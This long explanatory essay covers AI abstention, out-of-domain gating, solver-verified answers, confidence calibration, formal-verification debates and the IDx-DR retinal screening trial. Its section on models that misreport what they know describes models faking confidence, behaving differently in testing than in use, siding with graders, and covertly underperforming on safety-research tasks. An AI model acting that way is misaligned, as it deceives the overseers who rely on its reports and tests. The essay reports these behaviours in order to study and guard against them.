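Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the non-overlapping case can be impossible to learn even if the learner can collect any finite number of examples. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many domains, so the examples alone don't show how far the domain extends around each one.

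Outside inputs can be detected if they all lie more than a known distance from everything inside the domain. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure considers every domain that could have produced the examples, and admits an input only if it could not be an outside input under any of them. When the distance is known, the procedure admits any input within that distance of a past example. It therefore never admits an outside input, and it admits more inside inputs as examples accumulate. El-Yaniv and Wiener's clerk followed the same principle by deciding only the cases on which all the remaining policies agreed.

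Refund questions that an airline's rules cover can closely resemble ones they don't. "You cancelled my flight" and "I cancelled my flight" differ by one word, and an airline may well have rules for only one of them. An airline can also collect off-topic messages and train the gate on both on-topic and off-topic examples. The theory doesn't cover this approach, which helps mainly with the kinds of message the airline has collected. Practical detectors do reasonably well on standard tests, but Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the data in those tests may have properties that make detection easier, such as a clear separation between the groups.

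### The fake doctor's note

Some answers lie partly inside a domain and partly outside it. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which ARc might mark as valid if the policy has no variable to record that the note is fake.

Suppose a school's rule is that a student with a doctor's note may submit homework late. The policy has one variable for having a note and another for being allowed to submit late. If a student has a fake note, the translator sets the first variable to "true" and drops the word "fake", because no variable records it. The conclusion that the student may submit late follows from the rule, so the verdict is Valid. Comparing three translations doesn't catch the error, because all three use the same variables and agree after dropping the same word.

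A reply such as "You are owed a refund, and it will arrive within three days" is easier to handle. If the policy covers refunds but not payment times, the system can split the reply into two claims and mark only the first as confirmed. Splitting doesn't fix the homework claim, because the missing word changes the meaning of the part the solver checked.

The school could add a variable for whether the note is genuine, but a student's note could still be expired or belong to a sibling. A stricter gate could require the translator to account for every phrase, and could refuse to confirm an answer if a phrase that might matter has no variable. A language model would have to judge which phrases might matter, and coverage would fall because customers include a lot of background in their messages.

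Wen and colleagues' framework scores each reason to abstain and combines the scores into one number between full refusal and a full answer. One number for the whole reply is too coarse for the refund example, where one claim has a derivation and the other has no support.

### Two policies and one cancelled flight

A question may also need two components. Suppose the airline sells travel insurance, and a customer with a $400 ticket asks how much they would get back in total if their flight were cancelled. The refund component confirms $400. The insurance component has the rule "pay the ticket price minus anything the airline refunds", but nobody fills in its refund field, which defaults to zero, so it also confirms $400. The chatbot adds the two and gives a total of $800, though the customer is entitled to only $400.

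Combining verified answers is sound in principle, because in ordinary logic extra premises never cancel a conclusion. If each answer follows from its own policy and premises, both follow from the two policies and all the premises together. This is useful only if the words mean the same in both policies and all the premises can be true at once. Here the premises can't all be true, because the insurance component assumes that the airline refunds nothing, and the refund component has just shown that it refunds $400.

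A solver that received both policies and both sets of premises would return Impossible, but when the two components run separately, each returns Valid. AWS recommends that each policy focus on one domain because such policies are easier to maintain. An airline that follows this advice needs a joint check before it combines two confirmed answers. The joint check takes longer because it involves more variables, which AWS warns slow validation. It also misses differences in meaning that cause no contradiction. For example, "cancelled" may mean cancelled by the airline in one policy but include cancellations due to a passenger's illness in the other.

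Sometimes there are too many contradictions to remove before reasoning begins, and in ordinary logic a single one makes every later verdict worthless. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use a logic in which a contradiction affects only the statements connected with it. Their system separately asks a language model whether it can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it. The model's knowledge is inconsistent if it can do both and incomplete if it can do neither, as happened with the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492.

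In one test, the system started with 228 statements about the safety of medicines and inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions, including some involving inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe in asthma, and could still reason about the rest. The system wasn't designed to join separate components, but it could flag a conflict between two policies for a person to resolve. Its proofs are no more reliable than the language model's judgments of the basic statements.

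### How general models handle questions without an answer

A general model gets the questions that the gate turns away, and some of those have no answer as they stand. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They collected 20 data sets and identified six reasons to abstain:

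- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
- the situation described lacks a necessary detail
- the question could mean several things

In tests of 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell on math problems from which researchers had deleted facts needed for a solution. Some models expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

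Researchers have since confirmed that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate skills. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in models' written reasoning. Even after being trained to abstain, a 30-billion-parameter model noticed missing information in 77.8% of the incomplete questions but abstained on only 63.6%.

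Judge-Then-Solve trains the model itself to write down whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model writes "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. Models trained this way abstained nearly every time they detected a gap, but still answered when they failed to detect one.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify missing information. The researchers therefore trained small models with a reward that penalizes reasoning beyond that point, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Before this training, every reasoning model they tested had abstained less reliably than a group of 83 people.

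The models in those training experiments are small, but the leading models of autumn 2026 have related problems. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, asked eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, always with the option to abstain. They then replaced the right answers with wrong ones. With no correct option left, the models should have abstained much more often, but abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average.

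OpenAI's Astra had the largest increase in abstention rate, from 63.0% to 74.1%, so most of its abstentions were unrelated to the missing answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right answer was available, and rarely did when it wasn't. These results partly reflect gaps in the models' knowledge of obscure findings, since a model can't detect that a finding is missing from the list if it hasn't learned that finding.

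Simply offering the option to abstain changes how models answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models worked on data analysis tasks after the researchers had removed the data. Claude Opus 5.5 still earned credit for the expected answer 85% of the time. When the researchers added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", that rate fell to 37%, and the model chose the new option 59% of the time. It never chose this option when the data were complete.

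The order of events matters more once a model can act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks did little to predict skill at abstaining.

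Some agents abstained too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel first, and only then find that no suitable seat exists and report the problem, leaving the passenger with no flight. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working, so checking the customer's request at the start can't catch it. The system has to check again before every step it can't undo.

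### Verifying first, estimating second, abstaining last

A system can use both approaches by confirming what it can and labelling the rest. The simplest labels are "verified" and "unverified". In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a language model translate a logic puzzle into a program for a solver. The model then writes two small test cases for every rule, one that the rule should allow and one that it should forbid. For the rule that Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs, the forbidden case is that both repair televisions. If the program passes all the tests, the system returns the solver's answer marked as verified. Otherwise, it tries to fix the program, and if that fails too, it returns its best answer marked as unverified.

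The first two columns of results come from their tests with GPT-4. The last follows from their figures for overall accuracy.

| Test | Answers verified | Verified answers right | Unverified answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 21.7% | 94.0% | 65% |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 25.0% | 98.0% | 75% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 43.7% | 100% | 82% |
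| PrOntoQA (artificial deductions) | 66.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (artificial deductions) | 75.2% | 98.7% | 96% |

Every verified answer was right after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected mistakes in the tests' answer keys. The first two tests contributed only about 50 verified answers each, so the true error rate on each could still be up to 6%. GPT-4 is an old model, and current models would get many more answers right in both columns.

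The table also shows why a yes-or-no label isn't enough. An answer labeled "unverified" had a 35% chance of being wrong on the law school puzzles and a 4% chance on ProofWriter. A calibrated confidence would let a reader tell these cases apart.

A fuller design has three levels. The system confirms an answer if it can, otherwise gives the general model's answer with its confidence, and abstains if the confidence is below the threshold. It shouldn't treat every failure to confirm in the same way, however. For the refund desk, a sensible arrangement would be:

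| What happens | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The component confirms the answer | Sends it, with the confirmed claim marked |
| The component refutes the answer | Has the chatbot revise it and checks again |
| The rules leave the answer open | Asks for the missing fact or passes the question to a clerk |
| The customer's details contradict the rules | Passes the question to a clerk |
| The component runs out of time | Sends the model's answer with its confidence, if high enough |
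| The question is outside the domain | Sends the model's answer with its confidence, if high enough |
| The model's confidence is too low | Passes the question to a clerk |

The third row matters most. If the solver has shown that the refund rules don't decide the case of a flight that left five hours late, a model that answers "yes, 97%" shouldn't overrule it, because a confident guess would hide from the customer that the policy gives no answer.

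The general model's threshold also needs recalibrating, because the component removes many of the easier questions. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 questions score above the threshold, and the model alone would get 20 of them wrong, a selective risk of 3.2%. The component takes over 120 of those questions, all of which the model would have got right. The model still makes 20 mistakes on the remaining 500, so its selective risk rises to 4.0%, even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

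With the earlier figures for the gate, the complete system answers 642 questions, gets 27 wrong and passes 358 to clerks. Its "verified" answers are wrong 4.9% of the time, more often than the answers that carry only a confidence score. If the gate admitted 2 off-topic questions instead of 14 and the component answered one of them, the error rate for verified answers would fall to 0.7%. An airline should therefore measure the error rate behind each label before deciding which to present as more reliable.

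A system can also return several possible answers instead of choosing one or giving none. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train several slightly different versions of a model and record the lowest and highest probability the versions give each answer. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. For example, if the lowest probability for "refund" is 55% and the highest for "voucher" is 40%, it answers "refund". If the lowest for "refund" is 45% and the highest for "voucher" is 50%, it returns both.

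On multiple-choice questions, this system committed to one answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying text, the rule made the system commit less often, but it still gave a single answer to 65–71% of the questions, down from 87–92%.

### Checks that fail together

Designers often justify several layers of checking by multiplying their error rates. If two checks each miss 5% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25%. But if the second check misses half of the wrong answers that the first one misses, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many.

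The components of these systems are likely to make the same errors. The same language model may write the answer, serve as the gate and translate the question. If it reads "my flight was changed" as a change by the airline, it will probably do so in all three roles, and the solver will receive a consistent but mistaken account. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, but not in the case of the doctor's note, where any translator that has to use the school's variables will lose the word "fake".

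Clerks can measure the combined error rate by checking a sample of the answers that passed every layer. Multiplying the layers' separate error rates can't replace this check. The sample should include questions from outside the domain, since a sample of only refund questions would have missed almost all the errors in the example above.

### Using verified answers to train confidence

A verified component can also help the general model with questions that the component never receives. Each answer the component confirms or refutes is a labelled example, which developers can use to train the model to recognize its own mistakes without people having to mark the answers.

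Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models to abstain, using mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The obvious reward, like TruthRL's, scores "I don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one. With standard training methods, this sometimes produced a model that abstained on everything. Early in training, a model gets few answers right, so abstaining earns more reward on average than answering. Once the model nearly always abstains, it produces almost no right answers to learn from, and training stalls.

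Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

where c, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number. A model that stops solving problems therefore faces a strong push back towards trying, and a model that nearly always errs faces a strong push towards abstaining.

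On AIME, a school mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model's errors fell from 79.1% of the problems at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while it solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer. It also did better than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence at every level of caution compared. But it solved at most about 21% of the problems at the least cautious setting, so at least a third of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were wrong.

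This caution carried over to other subjects, but only slightly. On AbstentionBench, the model's score for abstaining on the right questions rose from 0.472 at a low setting to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. The score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would score about 0.62 across the whole set. Wen and colleagues found conflicting reports on whether models that learn to abstain in one domain also do so in others.

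The training labels are also limited, because a verified component labels only the questions it can settle, and those tend to be the clearer ones. If a model is right on 98% of those questions and 80% of the rest, confidence trained only on the first group will be too high for the second. An airline would still need clerks to grade some answers from outside the verified domain before it set a confidence threshold there.

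### Where to put the word "verified"

Most chatbot replies contain more than one claim. Suppose a reply contains ten, a verified component has confirmed three of them, and each of the other seven has a 90% chance of being right. If those seven are independent and the component is never wrong, the whole reply has about a 48% chance of being right (0.9^7). A customer who assumes that a "verified" label at the top covers the whole reply will be misled by at least one claim more than half the time.

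The label should therefore sit next to the claim it covers, and the other claims should carry their own confidence. The system can also state what it confirmed in words generated from the formula instead of repeating the chatbot's sentence. ARc's templates for putting rules into English could do this. In the homework example, the confirmed statement would read roughly "A student who has a doctor's note may submit homework late." A reader comparing it with the original claim could see that the word "fake" was missing.

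## Which guarantees survive a model that misreports what it knows?

All the errors discussed so far could be honest mistakes, such as misreading a message or lacking a fact. A model can also state a confidence that differs from its own best estimate. Suppose the airline trains its chatbot partly on customer ratings, and customers prefer replies that sound sure. The chatbot may learn to write "97%" when its internal estimate is closer to 60%. AI safety researchers worry most about a strategic version, in which a capable system misstates what it knows to bring about something its developers didn't want.

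ARc's solver doesn't use the model's stated 97% confidence, so a false confidence can't make it approve an invalid deduction. This is the main safety argument for verified components, since anyone can check a proof without trusting the model that produced it, while a stated confidence is the model's report about itself. The protection doesn't cover the translation of the customer's message, where the model could still misstate the facts.

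A statistical guarantee can also survive a dishonest model, provided the model behaves the same way with customers as it did in testing. A threshold set from marked test answers already allows for any exaggeration in them. But a model that can tell testing from real use could report accurately during the test and exaggerate afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, raise this problem for safety testing in general, because a system might detect features that appear only in the test environment.

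Checking answers after deployment helps, but calibration is an average, so the check can miss a few well-chosen misreports, even if they could do most of the harm. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence, and 95% of them are right. If it deliberately falsified 20 of them and still reported 95% confidence, its accuracy would fall to about 94.8%, a drop smaller than the usual chance variation in a sample of this size.

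### The case for demanding a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming that the world model is right. ARc doesn't need a world model to check an answer about refunds, because the answer only has to follow from the policy, but checking a claim that an action won't injure anyone does require one.

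The AI system can remain a black box, because people only need to trust the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They doubt that testing alone can do the same for AI. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

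*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) argues that agents built by other people should carry certificates of correct behaviour, even if we can't look inside them. The physicist Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, proposed that the law require at least quantitative safety bounds before artificial general intelligence is deployed, as it does for medicines.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a narrower case for certified correctness, requiring a symbolic checker only where people can state the hard constraints, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. In their main example, Sudoku, a neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A stronger network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles after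 sampling 4,096 solutions for each one. NeurASP, which uses a network only to read the digits and a solver to complete the puzzle, satisfied every constraint, given the digits it had read.

These are small, specialized networks, and their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, but the argument about trust doesn't depend on the scores. In Kong and colleagues' design, every output has to pass the checker, which the model can't bypass. If a candidate fails, the model gets a list of the violated constraints and tries again. After a set number of attempts, a conventional solver takes over. A chatbot that merely has access to a solver offers less protection because it may answer without calling the solver or ignore the result, and its claim to have checked an answer with the solver is itself a self-report.

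Kong and colleagues don't apply this standard consistently. As evidence that the pattern works beyond Sudoku, they cite a system that raised GPT-4's score on a programming benchmark from 80% to 91%. GPT-4 wrote the tests that guided its revisions, and about 9% of the final programs still failed the benchmark's own tests, so this kind of checking didn't guarantee correctness.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

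Most questions people ask a chatbot fail Kong and colleagues' first condition because nobody can write down the constraints. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Proving that, like proving honesty, would require a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs, which is the problem proofs were supposed to avoid.

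Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* develops the objections at length. Like Fetzer and Smith, he starts from the gap between a proof and the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code, but it didn't guarantee a safe landing or rule out a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

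Social facts are even harder to prove. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's reply won't misinform people. The developer doesn't know whether the reader will post the reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) shows how social facts enter a legal proof as premises. Lean's kernel checks the calculations in a patent dispute, but a machine learning model supplies the scores for how well a product matches the patent's claims. The paper states that trusting the kernel doesn't make the legal conclusion correct.

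Dickson also points out that a user can't tell whether a proof about a chatbot describes the system they are connected to. This is a serious problem for proofs about whole systems, but it matters much less for a proof of a single answer, because that proof comes with the answer and the user can check it on their own computer.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote with Tegmark one of the papers it criticizes, agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but not with his conclusion. He argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones that can be verified. He also thinks that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience and could ground the models. Another participant replied that a program's owner can prove what the program does, but can hardly prove that it will never trigger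 an unknown bug in someone else's server. When pressed on whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like system would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware. That aim is much more defensible, since designers of such systems can often state what must not happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world model may be wrong, and gave three replies. First, the guarantee can include the uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Second, an AI capable of elaborate dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions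 about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The second reply is the weakest. It shows that an accurate model could exist, but that model might be inside the system nobody trusts, in a form nobody can read. If people ask the system to write the model out, the proposer is again supplying its own premises. The third reply is correct, but stating an assumption doesn't make it true. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, says of the world model approach that "you've just moved it around a bit". He values formal verification, but would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong.

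Events since 2024 have favoured Omohundro on proofs and Dickson on models and specifications. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026, and the machine-checked proofs of that year went well beyond this. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications, where progress has been less dramatic.

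The British research agency ARIA has changed its plans for the programme Dalrymple led. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had dropped plans to fund specialized AI systems because general models were acquiring the same abilities. His successor, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. She expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that help people inspect them.

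### A predictor with no reason to mislead

Learned calibration can cover the premises that a proof assumes, such as that a sensor works or that a world model fits the situation, because a general model can put a probability on any claim. Dalrymple and colleagues' design itself needs such probabilities. One of its authors, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also pursuing an ambitious plan to obtain them from a system that would have no incentive to misreport. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

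*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when it estimates that the risk of harm is too high. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, contrasts this with today's assistants. Training a model to please people rewards it for the effects of its answers, which encourages flattery and unintended goals.

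Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how training should prevent a model from misreporting what it knows. The first step is to separate claims from facts in the data. Air Canada's false reply to Jake Moffatt would enter as "the airline's chatbot wrote that customers can apply within 90 days". "Customers can apply within 90 days" is a separate statement, and the data don't settle whether it is true. To explain why the chatbot wrote what it did, the system must estimate how likely that statement is to be true. A user can then ask about the fact itself rather than what someone would say about it.

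The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from the system's starting assumptions and data by the rules of probability. Training never rewards or selects a version of the system for what its answers cause after release. If a price forecast moves the market, for example, training does not reward the system for moving it. Bengio and colleagues call the result honest in the sense of "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". The result can still be wrong if the data are poor or the starting assumptions are bad.

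Training could produce a dangerous system by accident, so they also prove a bound:

probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems at any level of training error, before training favours some systems over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, to use invented numbers, the probability of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both R and C should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers and nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

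The bound therefore applies to disasters that require many false answers, so it doesn't cover a customer misled by a single mistaken one. The separate argument for accuracy depends on the assumption that the system's probabilities approach the posterior on the questions users will ask, and whether they do is most of what an airline would want to know. The paper also sets requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm.

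Even a system trained this way might know things it doesn't report. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to reveal them "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the hope that the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie". The 2026 paper gives a more cautious account, in which the system has to express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language and training penalizes statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the system's internal representations could contain beliefs it can't put into words, and that the problem is "not fully resolved".

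### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Most methods for training confidence have a more basic weakness. They reward a model for accurate confidence on questions with known answers, and developers hope this accuracy carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

Two models could earn the same reward in training if one reports its own probability that an answer is true and the other reports the probability that the grader will mark it true. When the grader has the right answer, the two numbers agree, so no test on checkable questions would tell the models apart. But on a question with no known answer, both models might give a theory a 30% chance of being true even though nearly every human expert accepts it. The first model would then report 30%, while the second might report 90%.

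Some evidence suggests that training can produce the second habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose the difference.

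Both results concern what models do, not the probabilities they state. The o3 experiment makes the grader-pleasing habit more plausible, but when the grader knows the truth, a model with that habit does best by reporting accurately. The Astra result shows that a model's performance can depend on the task's description, so a test under one description may not predict behaviour under another. It doesn't show that the model would overstate its confidence, since a model that did worse work and lowered its confidence to match would still be calibrated. With a proof checker, hidden underperformance reduces the number of proofs but can't make the checker accept a false one.

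Studies of whether calibration transfers between checkable subjects give mixed results. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports the most encouraging one. A small model trained only on mathematics was tested on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. It got very few right, but its confidence was much better calibrated than before training and rivalled that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, leading models of 2025. It also compared well on how reliably its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so it hadn't simply learned to report low confidence on everything. The paper concludes that a model can learn calibration as a skill separate from knowledge.

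In other results, whether calibration carries over to a new domain depends on the training method. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tested math-trained models on programming and programming-trained models on mathematics. Models trained with the paper's own method, CREDO, remained the best calibrated. RLCR, Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence, matched CREDO's calibration error on code when models were trained on code, but not when the domain changed.

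Corrections to models' confidence can fail to transfer even between two sets of school mathematics problems. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted on GSM8K, a standard set, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether signs of confidence in models' internal activity carried over between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The gains were "highly inconsistent", and the researchers limited their claims to transfer within a domain.

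Training on a wider range of questions seems to help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate calibrator trained on seven question sets, including facts, science and mathematics, and tested on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents that was not used in its training. Its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best version trained directly on GAIA. Transfer worked best between tasks that require similar kinds of thinking, which is a reason to doubt that training on arithmetic and trivia would prepare a model to judge a historical explanation or career advice.

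Without such training, stated confidence can be uninformative. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy when models trained to follow instructions answered scientific questions. The models mostly gave high scores whatever the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that such scores may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty".

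These studies all used questions with known answers, because calibration can't be measured without them. They show how well calibration transfers from one checkable subject to another, so applying their results to uncheckable questions is an extrapolation. Bengio and colleagues suggest indirect tests, such as whether a system gives the same probability when a claim is rephrased or translated, and whether its probabilities for contradictory claims are consistent. A model that fails these tests is misreporting something or is confused. Passing them proves much less, because a model that gave 90% to whatever its grader believed and 10% to the opposite would also pass.

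## What does each approach require in medicine, law and other high-stakes work?

A hospital that screens patients with AI, or an airline that answers customers with it, may have to explain a mistake to a regulator or court, which will ask for evidence that the organization had good reason to rely on the system. Verified components and trained calibration produce different kinds of evidence.

| | Verified component | Model with a confidence threshold |
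|---|---|---|
| Reason to trust an answer | Rules that a responsible person has approved, plus a sample of translations that people have checked | Marked test cases that resemble the ones the system will meet |
| Limits of use | The questions that the rules cover | The people, equipment and settings in the test |
| Record of each answer | The premises, the rules applied and their version | The score, the threshold and the model's version |
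| Usual reason for going out of date | A new policy or law | New kinds of question, new equipment or a new model |
| Repair | Correct the rule and have its owner approve it | Mark new cases and reset the threshold |
| After an abstention | A person answers and may add a missing rule | A person answers and may add the case to the test data |

Medicine mostly has to use the right-hand column, because doctors can seldom write down exact rules for recognizing a disease.

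### A retinal scanner that rejects bad photographs

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting it. Staff at a doctor's office photograph each eye twice. One algorithm checks that the images show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If the images pass, a second algorithm reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who do should see an eye specialist.

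*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites. Professional photographers took more detailed pictures of the patients' eyes than the system used, and an independent centre produced grades from them for 852 patients.

| IDx-DR's result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
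| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Images not good enough | 10 | 23 |

The device gave a result for 96.1% of patients (its coverage), and 90 of those 819 results were wrong, a selective risk of 11%. These errors include both false alarms, which lead to unnecessary appointments, and missed cases, which can result in patients losing their sight. False alarms made up 27% of the positive results, and missed cases made up 4.3% of the negative results. The trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, so the eye disease was more common than in an ordinary clinic. If 10% of patients had it and the device performed equally well, about half of its positive results would be false alarms, but only 1.5% of its negative results would be missed cases.

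The 33 patients without a result were no healthier than the others, since 10 of them had the disease. According to the FDA's record, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, clinics should retest such patients immediately or refer them to a specialist. If a clinic sent all 33 home as healthy, the share of diseased patients it caught would fall from 87.4% to 83.2%, below the trial's 85% minimum. If it referred all 33, the share would be 88.0%.

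Reaching 96% coverage also required at least one repeat attempt for about 35% of patients and drops to widen the pupils of 24%. At the published percentages, staff would make about 900 repeat attempts for every 1,000 patients.

IDx validated the device with a trial rather than a proof, which would have required a formal definition of a diseased retina that nobody has. The trial was a much harder test than earlier laboratory work, in which an almost identical system had caught 97% of cases. The device caught about 87% in the trial, and Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a stricter reference standard and a less selective choice of patients. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected to miss 3 of every 100 diseased patients but would have missed about 13.

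Even so, the FDA asked for much of what a verified component would need. It limited the device to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The software logs every transaction. The federal rule for such devices, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, also requires the manufacturer to test under the expected conditions of use, report confidence intervals, measure how results vary with the operator and the camera, and provide training. The manufacturer must define in advance how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it makes a change that large to IDx-DR, it must file a new submission with the FDA before selling the changed device.

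Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. That result covered only retinopathy, so it could be correct even for a patient who was losing their sight to another cause.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review article, reports that the manufacturer takes on contractual liability for the device's results instead of the clinicians, and calls this exceptional. A company can more easily accept liability for a device with one task, one camera and a measured error rate than for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

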